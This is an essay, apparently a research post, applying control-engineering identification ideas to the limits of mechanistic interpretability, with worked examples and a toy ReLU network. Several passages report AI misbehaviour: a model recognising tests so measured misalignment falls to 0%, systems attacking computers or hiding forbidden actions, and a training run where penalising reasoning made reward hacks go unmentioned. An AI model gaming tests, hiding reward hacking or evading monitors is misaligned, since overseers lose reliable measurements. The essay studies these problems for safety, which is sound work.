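| Causal abstraction | The alignment score is high | The search found a real match rather than creating one |
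| Probing with ablation | Behaviour changes, or does not | The concept sits in one place, and the ablation removes all of it |

Lin and Liu checked whether published papers state such assumptions. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section dedicated to these assumptions. Depending on the coding rule, 19 to 26 of the papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without stating what else the claim required.

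This is weak evidence about the field. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would not have seen a section deep in a paper. They also agreed little better than chance on how much each paper disclosed ($\kappa=0.26$). A separate audit, in which one coder searched the main texts of ten papers, also found no dedicated section, though six of the papers discussed some assumptions.

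Their proposed remedy has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.
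5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions were false.

For the name circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate pathways that are normally inactive, and that the difference in logits captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests. To test whether the circuit contains every pathway, a researcher could remove it and check whether the rest of the network can still do the task. To test whether patching activates inactive pathways, the researcher could hold later neurons within their normal ranges during the patch.

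## Deciding what a partial model can be used for

A model with a 5% error may be fine for one job and dangerous for another. In the 1990s, control engineers including Michel Gevers and Håkan Hjalmarsson built a field called identification for control around this observation. They judged a model more by how well a controller designed from it worked on the real system than by how closely its output matched recorded data.

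Let $G_0$ be the true system, $G$ the model and $C$ a controller that acts on the difference between the target and the output. With the loop closed, the output follows the target according to $GC/(1+GC)$, so the error that matters is

$$\frac{G_0C}{1+G_0C} - \frac{GC}{1+GC} = \frac{(G_0-G)\,C}{(1+G_0C)(1+GC)}$$

At frequencies where $GC$ and $G_0C$ are both large, the denominator is also large, so even a bad model does little harm. But a small modelling error can have a large effect where $1+G_0C$ is close to zero.

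### Two pairs of systems

Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems* gives two pairs of systems that show both effects. The controller is unit feedback ($C=1$), so the input is the target minus the output. The poles in the table are the values of $s$ at which a transfer function becomes infinite. A pole at $p$ adds a term $e^{pt}$ to the response, which decays if the real part of $p$ is negative and grows if it is positive.

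| System | Response to a constant input of 1 | Poles under unit feedback | Response to a constant target of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\frac{100}{s+1}$ | Settles at 100 | −101 | Settles at 0.990 |
| $\frac{100}{s-1}$ | Grows without limit | −99 | Settles at 1.010 |
| $\frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}$ | Settles at 100 | −83.9 and $1.46 \pm 43.9i$ | Oscillates more and more widely |

Without feedback, the output of one of the first two systems settles, while the output of the other grows without bound. With feedback, the systems become $100/(s+101)$ and $100/(s+99)$, which behave almost identically, so an engineer who mistook one for the other would still build a good controller.

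The first and third systems look alike without feedback. Their responses to a constant input never differ by more than 4.5% of the final value, and many engineers would accept that as a good fit. Under feedback, the poles of the third system solve

$$s^3 + 81s^2 + 1680s + 161600 = 0$$

and a cubic of this form has all its roots on the stable side only if $81\times1680$ exceeds 161,600. It is 136,080, so the loop is unstable, and the oscillation doubles in size about every half second. The two extra lags of 0.025 seconds cause this. At 41 radians per second, a signal comes back from one trip around the loop upside down and 19% larger. Because the controller subtracts it, each correction pushes the output further the wrong way.

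For this controller, the engineer needs an accurate model near 41 radians per second, but the model can be less accurate for slow signals. Data collected while a controller is running tend to emphasise the frequencies that matter for control. In 1996, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and Franky De Bruyne showed that for some types of controller design, such data also lead to better controllers than data collected without feedback, provided the model structure contains the system. The experiment still needs an outside test signal to avoid the feedback trap. The right controller to use in the experiment is the one the engineer has yet to design, so in practice engineers repeat the process several times, fitting a model, improving the controller and collecting new data.

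Sivaranjani and colleagues point out that a model fitted to a dissipative system may not be dissipative itself. A system is dissipative if, roughly, it can't release more energy than it has stored or received. Many design methods guarantee stability only for dissipative systems, so they don't apply to a model that has lost this property. It can be worth accepting a slightly worse fit to keep the model dissipative.

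### A model with an error bound

Robust control, whose uncertainty sets data can falsify, also provides a test of whether a design is safe. Alongside the nominal model $G$, the engineer supplies a bound $w(\omega)$ on its relative error at each frequency. If the true system has as many unstable poles as the model, and the controller stabilises the model, then it stabilises every system within the bound when

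$$w(\omega)\,\left|\frac{GC}{1+GC}\right| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency } \omega$$

Suppose the nominal model is $100/(s+1)$ and the engineer has bounded the effect of the two lags without knowing their form. With the tightest possible bound, the product peaks at 1.03 under unit feedback, so the design fails the test. Halving the controller's gain lowers the peak to 0.87, and the engineer can go ahead.

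This test can't approve the harmless pair, because $100/(s-1)$ has an unstable pole and the model doesn't. Glenn Vinnicombe devised a distance between systems that handles such cases. Provided a further condition on the two systems holds, it is the largest value over all frequencies of

$$\frac{|G_1-G_2|}{\sqrt{(1+|G_1|^2)(1+|G_2|^2)}}$$

The distance is 0.02 for the harmless pair and 0.89 for the dangerous one. Unit feedback on $100/(s+1)$ has a margin of 0.71 on the same scale, so the same feedback is guaranteed to stabilize any system less than 0.71 away. The engineer therefore has to choose the right kind of error as well as find a bound for it.

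### What could bound a neural network's error

Suppose a researcher knew that a circuit's margin between two answers was always within 0.5 logits of the network's on some class of prompts. Whenever the circuit's margin favored an answer by more than 0.5 logits, the network's margin would have to favor it too. An average faithfulness score doesn't support this inference for any single prompt.

The easiest substitute to obtain is the largest error seen in testing. If a researcher tests 999 independently drawn prompts, the chance that the next prompt from the same source produces a larger error than all of them is at most 1 in 1,000. This guarantee doesn't apply to prompts from other sources, and it doesn't limit how large that error could be.

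A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably stay faithful throughout a continuous region of inputs, or of replacement values for the missing components. The method joins the network and the circuit into one larger network, then uses a verification program to certify the relation between their outputs. The experiments use standard image-recognition networks from verification research. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) takes an approach closer to robust control. It merges neurons to get a smaller network that outputs a set of values guaranteed to include the original network's output. If every value in the set leads to the same classification, the original network must give that classification too.

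Regions of this kind suit images better than text. Any small change to an image's pixels gives another image, but the region around a word's vector may contain no other word, in which case a proof about that region would not cover a paraphrase.

### How understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on a network's performance over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 16.8 million possible sequences, so one can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about $2^{47}$ operations and doesn't require understanding how the network works.

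A shorter proof uses how the network works. The head attends mostly to large numbers, and each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number in the sequence. It then copies whatever it attends to. Because attention takes a weighted average, if no single distracting number can make the network answer wrongly, several together can't either. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one distractor), assuming the worst about their order.

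| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Further simplifications | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

The last column measures how much of the network's behaviour the proof treats as arbitrary. Going from the first row to the second makes the proof four million times shorter and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 weakens the guarantee by a further 25 points. The networks themselves are equally accurate in every row.

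Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy from its weights, and an argument that the bound is valid for any weights. A mistaken explanation can therefore produce a useless bound but not a false one. Faithfulness scores lack this guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the approach to grade explanations that researchers found by other means, since it rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

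The guarantees weaken because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever it leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case treatment a pessimal ablation. When they zeroed the part of attention that depends on position, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so that part is irrelevant by ordinary standards. A proof must still cover the most damaging combination of such unexplained parts. In one variant, bounding them more crudely cut the guarantee from 63% to 0.0003%.

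Errors also accumulate through the layers. If layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input by at most $K_l$, and the partial model adds a new error of at most $\delta_l$ there, the total error $\varepsilon_l$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

With $\delta_l=0.01$ and 18 layers, the bound is 0.18 if every $K_l$ is 1, but about 30 if every $K_l$ is 1.5. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) stops this growth by using LayerNorm, a rescaling step in many transformers. LayerNorm gives a vector of $d$ coordinates a mean of zero and squares that sum to $d$, so every coordinate lies within $\pm\sqrt{d-1}$ before any learned scaling. This limit holds at any depth, but it is loose. For $d=768$ it is about 28, while a typical coordinate has a size of about 1.

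Later researchers extended compact proofs to networks that learned group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the main obstacle to going further. It outlines how one could in principle build the proof from a crosscoder, a feature dictionary that covers several layers at once, using a layer-by-layer bound like the one above. That is some way from a useful guarantee about a large language model, which would also require an exact definition of the property to prove. Nobody has such a definition for "does no harm", though it is easy to write one for "reports the largest number".

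### How much trust each use needs

Most uses need less than a proof. They differ mainly in how soon someone would notice a mistake and how much it would cost.

| Use | What the partial model has to get right | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Enough to beat guessing | A wasted experiment |
| Debugging | The cause of one known fault | A repair that fails |
| Steering | The effect of one intervention, with its side effects | Unwanted changes elsewhere |
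| Monitoring | New cases, including rare ones | Missed harm, or too many false alarms |
| Certifying safety | The worst case within a stated domain | Harm that everyone thought impossible |

Existing methods are good enough to suggest hypotheses. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, but that is a good rate for generating hypotheses that someone will test anyway.

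*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the measured rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0% in Anthropic's tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only a direction that reduced the recognition, not a complete account of how the model recognises tests. The result was enough to show that the 0% was wrong, although the 8% doesn't measure how the model behaves in real use, because the subtraction removed only part of the recognition and may have disturbed other things. This kind of debugging is becoming routine at Anthropic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has put significant effort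 into investigating incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Steering is a form of control, so the lesson of the transfer functions applies. If a researcher adds a fixed amount of some direction without measuring the result, nothing corrects an error in the predicted effect. If the researcher measures the effect and adjusts the amount, a rough estimate of the effect's strength is enough, as long as its sign is right and the measurement is accurate. Researchers also need to know which directions to try. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour. Side effects are harder to correct, because measuring the intended behaviour doesn't reveal them.

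Monitoring demands much more, because the monitor has to work on conversations that nobody has checked. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of these while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises almost 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. That may be acceptable if a quick second check follows, but not if the monitor blocks conversations by itself.

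Companies want such monitors anyway, because monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less effective. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which seems the right judgment for a partial model without an error bound. They can still add protection if they catch some of what other checks miss.

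No partial model can yet certify that a large language model is safe, so companies argue for safety from many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into numbered claims with different degrees of confidence. For example, it calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of the training process and an alignment assessment. Other claims concern whether the company would contain the harm if the models were misaligned. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Interpretability can strengthen individual steps in such an argument without having to support all of them.

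### Useful tools or full understanding

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues want researchers to choose problems that stand directly in the way of safe advanced AI, work on those where interpretability has an advantage, and measure progress by experiment. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which stand in for problems they expect later. Anthropic's team now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic science on how models think and generalise.

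Identification for control supports much of this. An engineer who knows what a model will be used for can tell which errors matter, and a complete model of the plant would have been wasted effort for the harmless pair.

But the engineer needed the full transfer functions to tell that pair from the dangerous one. Someone who has tested a tool only on a proxy task doesn't know which omitted detail will matter as the extra lag did. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and name the fidelity of proxies as an open problem. The grey-box reactor model outperformed the black box only when conditions moved outside the training range, and future AI systems will be a change of conditions too. Compact proofs also suggest that fidelity matters, since more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

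Newton could not have planned mechanics around the uses that people later found for it, and a rule that work must prove useful within a few years would exclude a lot of basic research. Defenders of the pragmatic approach reply that most progress comes from people solving particular problems, and that a full account of a large network may never arrive. It is sensible to choose between the approaches according to the intended use. Crude models are good enough for debugging and forming hypotheses, because the next experiment will expose mistakes. They are not good enough for certification, which will need the slower work if it ever relies on interpretability.

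### Acting on a model changes it

Developers often use what they learn from modelling a neural network to train it further, so the network changes in a way that a water tank wouldn't. The partial model then describes weights that nobody uses any more. If fine-tuning turns a feature's direction by 60 degrees, a probe along the old direction picks up only half of the signal, and an alarm set for the full signal may never go off.

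Training against the measurement itself is worse. Let $x$ be the amount of bad behaviour and $y=cx$ what a monitor registers. Training that penalises $y$ can succeed by lowering $x$ or by lowering $c$, which only makes the monitor less sensitive to the behaviour. We can't tell from the record of $y$ which of the two happened.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't feed into any production model. During training, words related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the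 solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there were 126, of which 46 were silent and 80 open. Counting only the open hacks would have suggested that hacking had fallen by a tenth, when it had risen by a quarter. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

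A monitor that reads activations has the same problem. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting a behaviour, they may have removed the behaviour or only moved its traces to where the probe can't detect them. Choosing among many training runs by the probe's reading applies the same pressure more slowly, even if training never penalises that reading directly.

### Keeping a partial model in use

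Control engineers deal with changing plants all the time, and most of their remedies carry over.

A partial model needs to be re-identified whenever the network's weights change. Researchers should therefore keep the prompts, interventions and random controls from the original study and run them again after each change. A probe may only need refitting, but a circuit may have gained or lost components. The test set should also include some new prompts, because the change may have created a behaviour that the old ones don't trigger.

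**Watch the residuals.** The full network is always available for comparison, so a researcher can run the partial model beside it on a sample of real traffic. Small persistent errors are easy to miss one at a time, and engineers often add them up instead:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - k\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the size of the residual on prompt $t$, and $k$ is set slightly above its usual average. If the average is normally 0.3 logits and $k$ is 0.4, the sum stays near zero. If an update raises the average to 0.6, the sum grows by 0.2 per prompt and passes an alarm level of 5 after about 25 prompts. A monitor's residual has to come from an independent check that nobody has trained against. In Google's case, the features of the solutions showed what the written reasoning no longer showed.

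A partial model should come with a stated domain of validity. For a circuit, this might be English prompts of up to 60 tokens with two names, on one version of the weights, with an error below 0.5 logits on 99% of tested prompts. The statement should also give the model's intended use, since a circuit that is good enough to suggest experiments may be useless as an alarm.

A company that relies on an internal monitor can choose a fallback in advance for when the residual alarm goes off or a prompt falls outside the domain, just as an aircraft's flight computer can switch to a simpler control law when its sensors disagree. The company might send the conversation to a human reviewer, withdraw the model's access to tools, or return to the previous version of the model until someone has repeated the identification.

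## A small network taken through every step

A domain of validity is easiest to state for a network small enough to work out on paper. The one below is a constructed illustration, with hand-picked weights instead of learned ones. It has two inputs, three ReLU units and one output:

$$h_1=\text{relu}(x_1), \qquad h_2=\text{relu}(x_1+x_2-3), \qquad h_3=\text{relu}(2x_1)$$

$$y = h_1 + 4h_2 + 0.5h_3$$

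Suppose a researcher can run this network and read or overwrite its hidden units, but has not yet looked at the weights. The researcher guesses that only $x_1$ matters and chooses the partial model $\hat y = \theta\,\text{relu}(x_1)$, where $\theta$ is the only unknown.

### Four inputs and a perfect fit

The researcher first tries every combination of 0 and 1. The output is 0 when $x_1=0$ and 2 when $x_1=1$, whatever $x_2$ is, so $\theta=2$ fits perfectly. The sum inside $h_2$ is at most $1+1-3=-1$, so $h_2$ stays at zero. In terms of persistent excitation, these inputs are rich enough to determine $\theta$ but not the effect of $h_2$.

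To find out which units produce the output, the researcher writes $y=c_1h_1+c_2h_2+c_3h_3$ and computes the Fisher information matrix for the three output weights. For measurement errors of size one, it is

$$F = \sum \begin{pmatrix} h_1\\h_2\\h_3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} h_1&h_2&h_3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&4\\0&0&0\\4&0&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is singular for two reasons. The middle row is zero because $h_2$ was never active, and the bottom row is twice the top one because $h_3$ is always twice $h_1$. The data determine only the combination $c_1+2c_3=2$, so $c_1=101$ and $c_3=-49.5$ would fit just as well as the real weights. Larger inputs would activate $h_2$ and make it possible to estimate $c_2$, but no input can distinguish the effect of $c_1$ from that of $c_3$, since $\text{relu}(2x_1)=2\,\text{relu}(x_1)$ for every $x_1$.

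*Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) shows that a neural network's information matrix is singular for a wide range of parameters, whereas a simple logistic model's matrix is invertible whenever the input varies. But in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of weights that the network's function determines completely, apart from reordering and rescaling the units.

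The network here has a suitable architecture, but its weights lie outside that region because $h_1$ and $h_3$ switch on at the same place. If $h_3$ were $\text{relu}(2x_1-1)$, runs at $x_1=1$ and $x_1=2$ would be enough to separate $c_1$ from $c_3$. Merging $h_1$ and $h_3$ into one unit would also remove the ambiguity. Merging may not be enough in other networks. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed networks that have no redundant units but whose weights can still vary without changing the function.

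Someone who could see only inputs and outputs would face a harder problem. The network has 13 weights and biases, counting the zeros. Rescaling the three hidden units accounts for three of these, which leaves ten numbers to find from four outputs. For larger networks, *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives conditions for whether a finite set of inputs determines the weights, at least among nearby values. A computer can test these conditions by calculating gradients and matrix ranks.

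### Zeroing one unit

An intervention can separate the two weights, which no input could do. The table shows what the intervention would do at $x_1=1$ in three networks that compute the same function. The middle row is the real network.

| Output weights | Normal output | $h_1$ set to 0 | $h_1$ set to its mean, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1=2,\ c_3=0$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $c_1=1,\ c_3=0.5$ | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
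| $c_1=0,\ c_3=1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Zeroing $h_1$ lowers the output from 2 to 1, so $c_1=1$. The known combination then gives $c_3=0.5$. The two units contribute equally to the output even though $c_1$ is twice $c_3$, because $h_3$ is twice $h_1$.

Replacing $h_1$ by its mean lowers the output by only 0.5. Dividing each change in output by the change in $h_1$ gives the same result for zeroing and for the mean. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, with $x_1=0$ as the partner of $x_1=1$, zeroing is a full swap ($\lambda=-1$) and the mean is the midpoint ($\lambda=0$). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimises the model's loss. If the loss is the squared change in output over these four inputs, that constant is also 0.5.

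The mean depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. If $x_1$ takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, the mean of $h_1$ is 1, and replacing $h_1$ with that mean when $x_1=1$ changes nothing. A researcher who tested only that input would conclude that $h_1$ is irrelevant. The choice of replacement value also affected the results in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, where some neurons mattered when set to zero but hardly at all when set to their mean.

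### Forcing the silent unit

At the input $(1,1)$, the researcher now sets $h_2$ to 1. The output rises from 2 to 6, which gives $c_2=4$. But $h_2$ is dormant on all four inputs, like the second unit in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, so the change doesn't show that the network ever uses $h_2$. It is still a good reason to look for inputs that activate $h_2$.

A search for directions could also exploit this path. Patching along equal parts of $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a run with $x_1=1$ into one with $x_1=0$, gives an output of 2.5, more than the source run's own output of 2. Checking the patch's size would not reveal the problem, because the patch moves the activations by 0.7 while the two runs differ by 2.2. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the runs.

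### Nine inputs and one failure

The researcher extends the test to every combination of 0, 1 and 2. Only $(2,2)$ activates $h_2$, and the output there is 8 instead of the predicted 4.

| $x_1$ | Output at $x_2=0$ | Output at $x_2=1$ | Output at $x_2=2$ | Prediction, $\theta=2$ | Prediction after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.07 |

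Refitting by least squares gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum x_1y}{\sum x_1^2} = \frac{38}{15} \approx 2.53$$

This reduces the sum of squared errors from 16 to 11.7 and raises the share of variance explained from 70% to 78%. Both percentages would be typical scores for a circuit. But the model is now exact on only the three inputs where the output is zero, whereas before it was exact on eight of the nine.

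Repeating the same nine inputs leaves the biased estimate unchanged, because it multiplies both sums by the same number. But the estimate would look more certain. After 100 repetitions, software that treated every run as new data would report a standard error of 0.03 instead of 0.31, which would put the original value of 2 about 18 standard errors away. Different inputs would change the estimate, as in the arctangent example from Schoukens and Ljung. With points spread evenly over the square from 0 to 2, it would settle at about 2.22.

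### Finding the missing term

The residuals after the refit are $r=y-\hat y$. The sum of $x_1r$ is zero, as it must be for any least-squares fit of this form. But the sum of $(x_2-1)\,r$ is 4, so the model is missing something that involves $x_2$.

Nine measurements of pure noise could easily produce a correlation of 0.48 by chance, so an engineer with noisy data might have ignored this pattern. The data here contain no noise, so the pattern can only be structural error.

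*A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) warns that models with too many parameters often pass residual tests. For example, the absurd weights $c_1=101$ and $c_3=-49.5$ leave no residual on the first four inputs.

The obvious repair is to add a multiple of $x_2-1$ to the model. The best multiple is $2/3$, but it removes only 23% of the squared error, and the largest residual is still at $(2,2)$. This suggests a term that matters only when both inputs are large. Two candidates are

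$$\text{relu}(x_1+x_2-3) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{relu}(x_1-1)\,\text{relu}(x_2-1)$$

Both candidates equal 1 at $(2,2)$ and 0 at the other eight points. With either one in the model, least squares gives the new term a coefficient of 4, returns $\theta$ to 2 and fits all nine outputs exactly. The researcher needs another input to choose between them. At $(1.5,1.5)$, the model predicts 3 with the first candidate and 4 with the second. The network outputs 3, which rules out the second candidate, the product.

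### Stating where the model holds

The researcher can now read the weights and check every case. The hidden units switch on or off only at two lines, $x_1=0$ and $x_1+x_2=3$, which divide the possible inputs into four regions.

| Region | Network's output | Error of $2\,\text{relu}(x_1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1\le0$, $x_1+x_2\le3$ | $0$ | 0 |
| $x_1>0$, $x_1+x_2\le3$ | $2x_1$ | 0 |
| $x_1\le0$, $x_1+x_2>3$ | $4(x_1+x_2-3)$ | $4(x_1+x_2-3)$ |
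| $x_1>0$, $x_1+x_2>3$ | $2x_1+4(x_1+x_2-3)$ | $4(x_1+x_2-3)$ |

If the intended use involves only non-negative inputs, the statement of validity is short: *The model $y=2\,\text{relu}(x_1)$ is exact for non-negative inputs with $x_1+x_2$ at most 3. On the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 2, its worst error is 4, at $(2,2)$.*

The model is therefore exact on seven eighths of the square, and someone whose inputs will always fall in that part can use it without the extra term. Random testing would have been a poor way to find the worst error, because there is a 46% chance that none of 100 random points from the square has an error above 3.

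The statement covers only the output, so it does not imply that the network computes $2\,\text{relu}(x_1)$ in one unit. The zeroing experiment showed that the network uses two.

The method in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies statements of this form for circuits. For the circuit made of $h_1$ and $h_3$, with $h_2$ held at zero, the smallest error bound it could certify is 0 on the part of the square where $x_1+x_2$ is at most 3, and 4 on the whole square. On the square, $h_2$ ranges from 0 to 1, and holding it at any other value in that range never makes the worst error larger than 4.

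### What large networks do not offer

We could do this analysis only because we knew the weights and the network had very few units. We could tell exactly when the partial model fails from three numbers in the formula for $h_2$, but a large language model has billions of such numbers.

The number of cases also grows quickly with the number of units. Three ReLU units have eight possible on/off combinations, only four of which occur here, but forty units have about a trillion. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other is coNP-complete, so no known method does this quickly in every case, although particular networks may be easier.

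Trained networks become hard to analyze at surprisingly small sizes. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks published in January 2026, includes one with 10 parameters that picks out the smaller of two numbers. The researchers rescaled its units, listed its regions and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 using a handful of operations. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

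ARC had to use approximate symmetries to limit the number of checks for a network with 32 parameters, the largest it believed it more or less fully understood. It also studied a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, and worked out what several units compute, including running maximums that leave out one number. But most of the other units were densely connected, and the small errors in the approximations mattered more as the units became more complex. The partial explanation did not give a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

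A language model adds another difficulty because its inputs are prompts rather than points in a square. To state the worst error on a class of prompts, we would first have to define exactly which prompts belong to the class.
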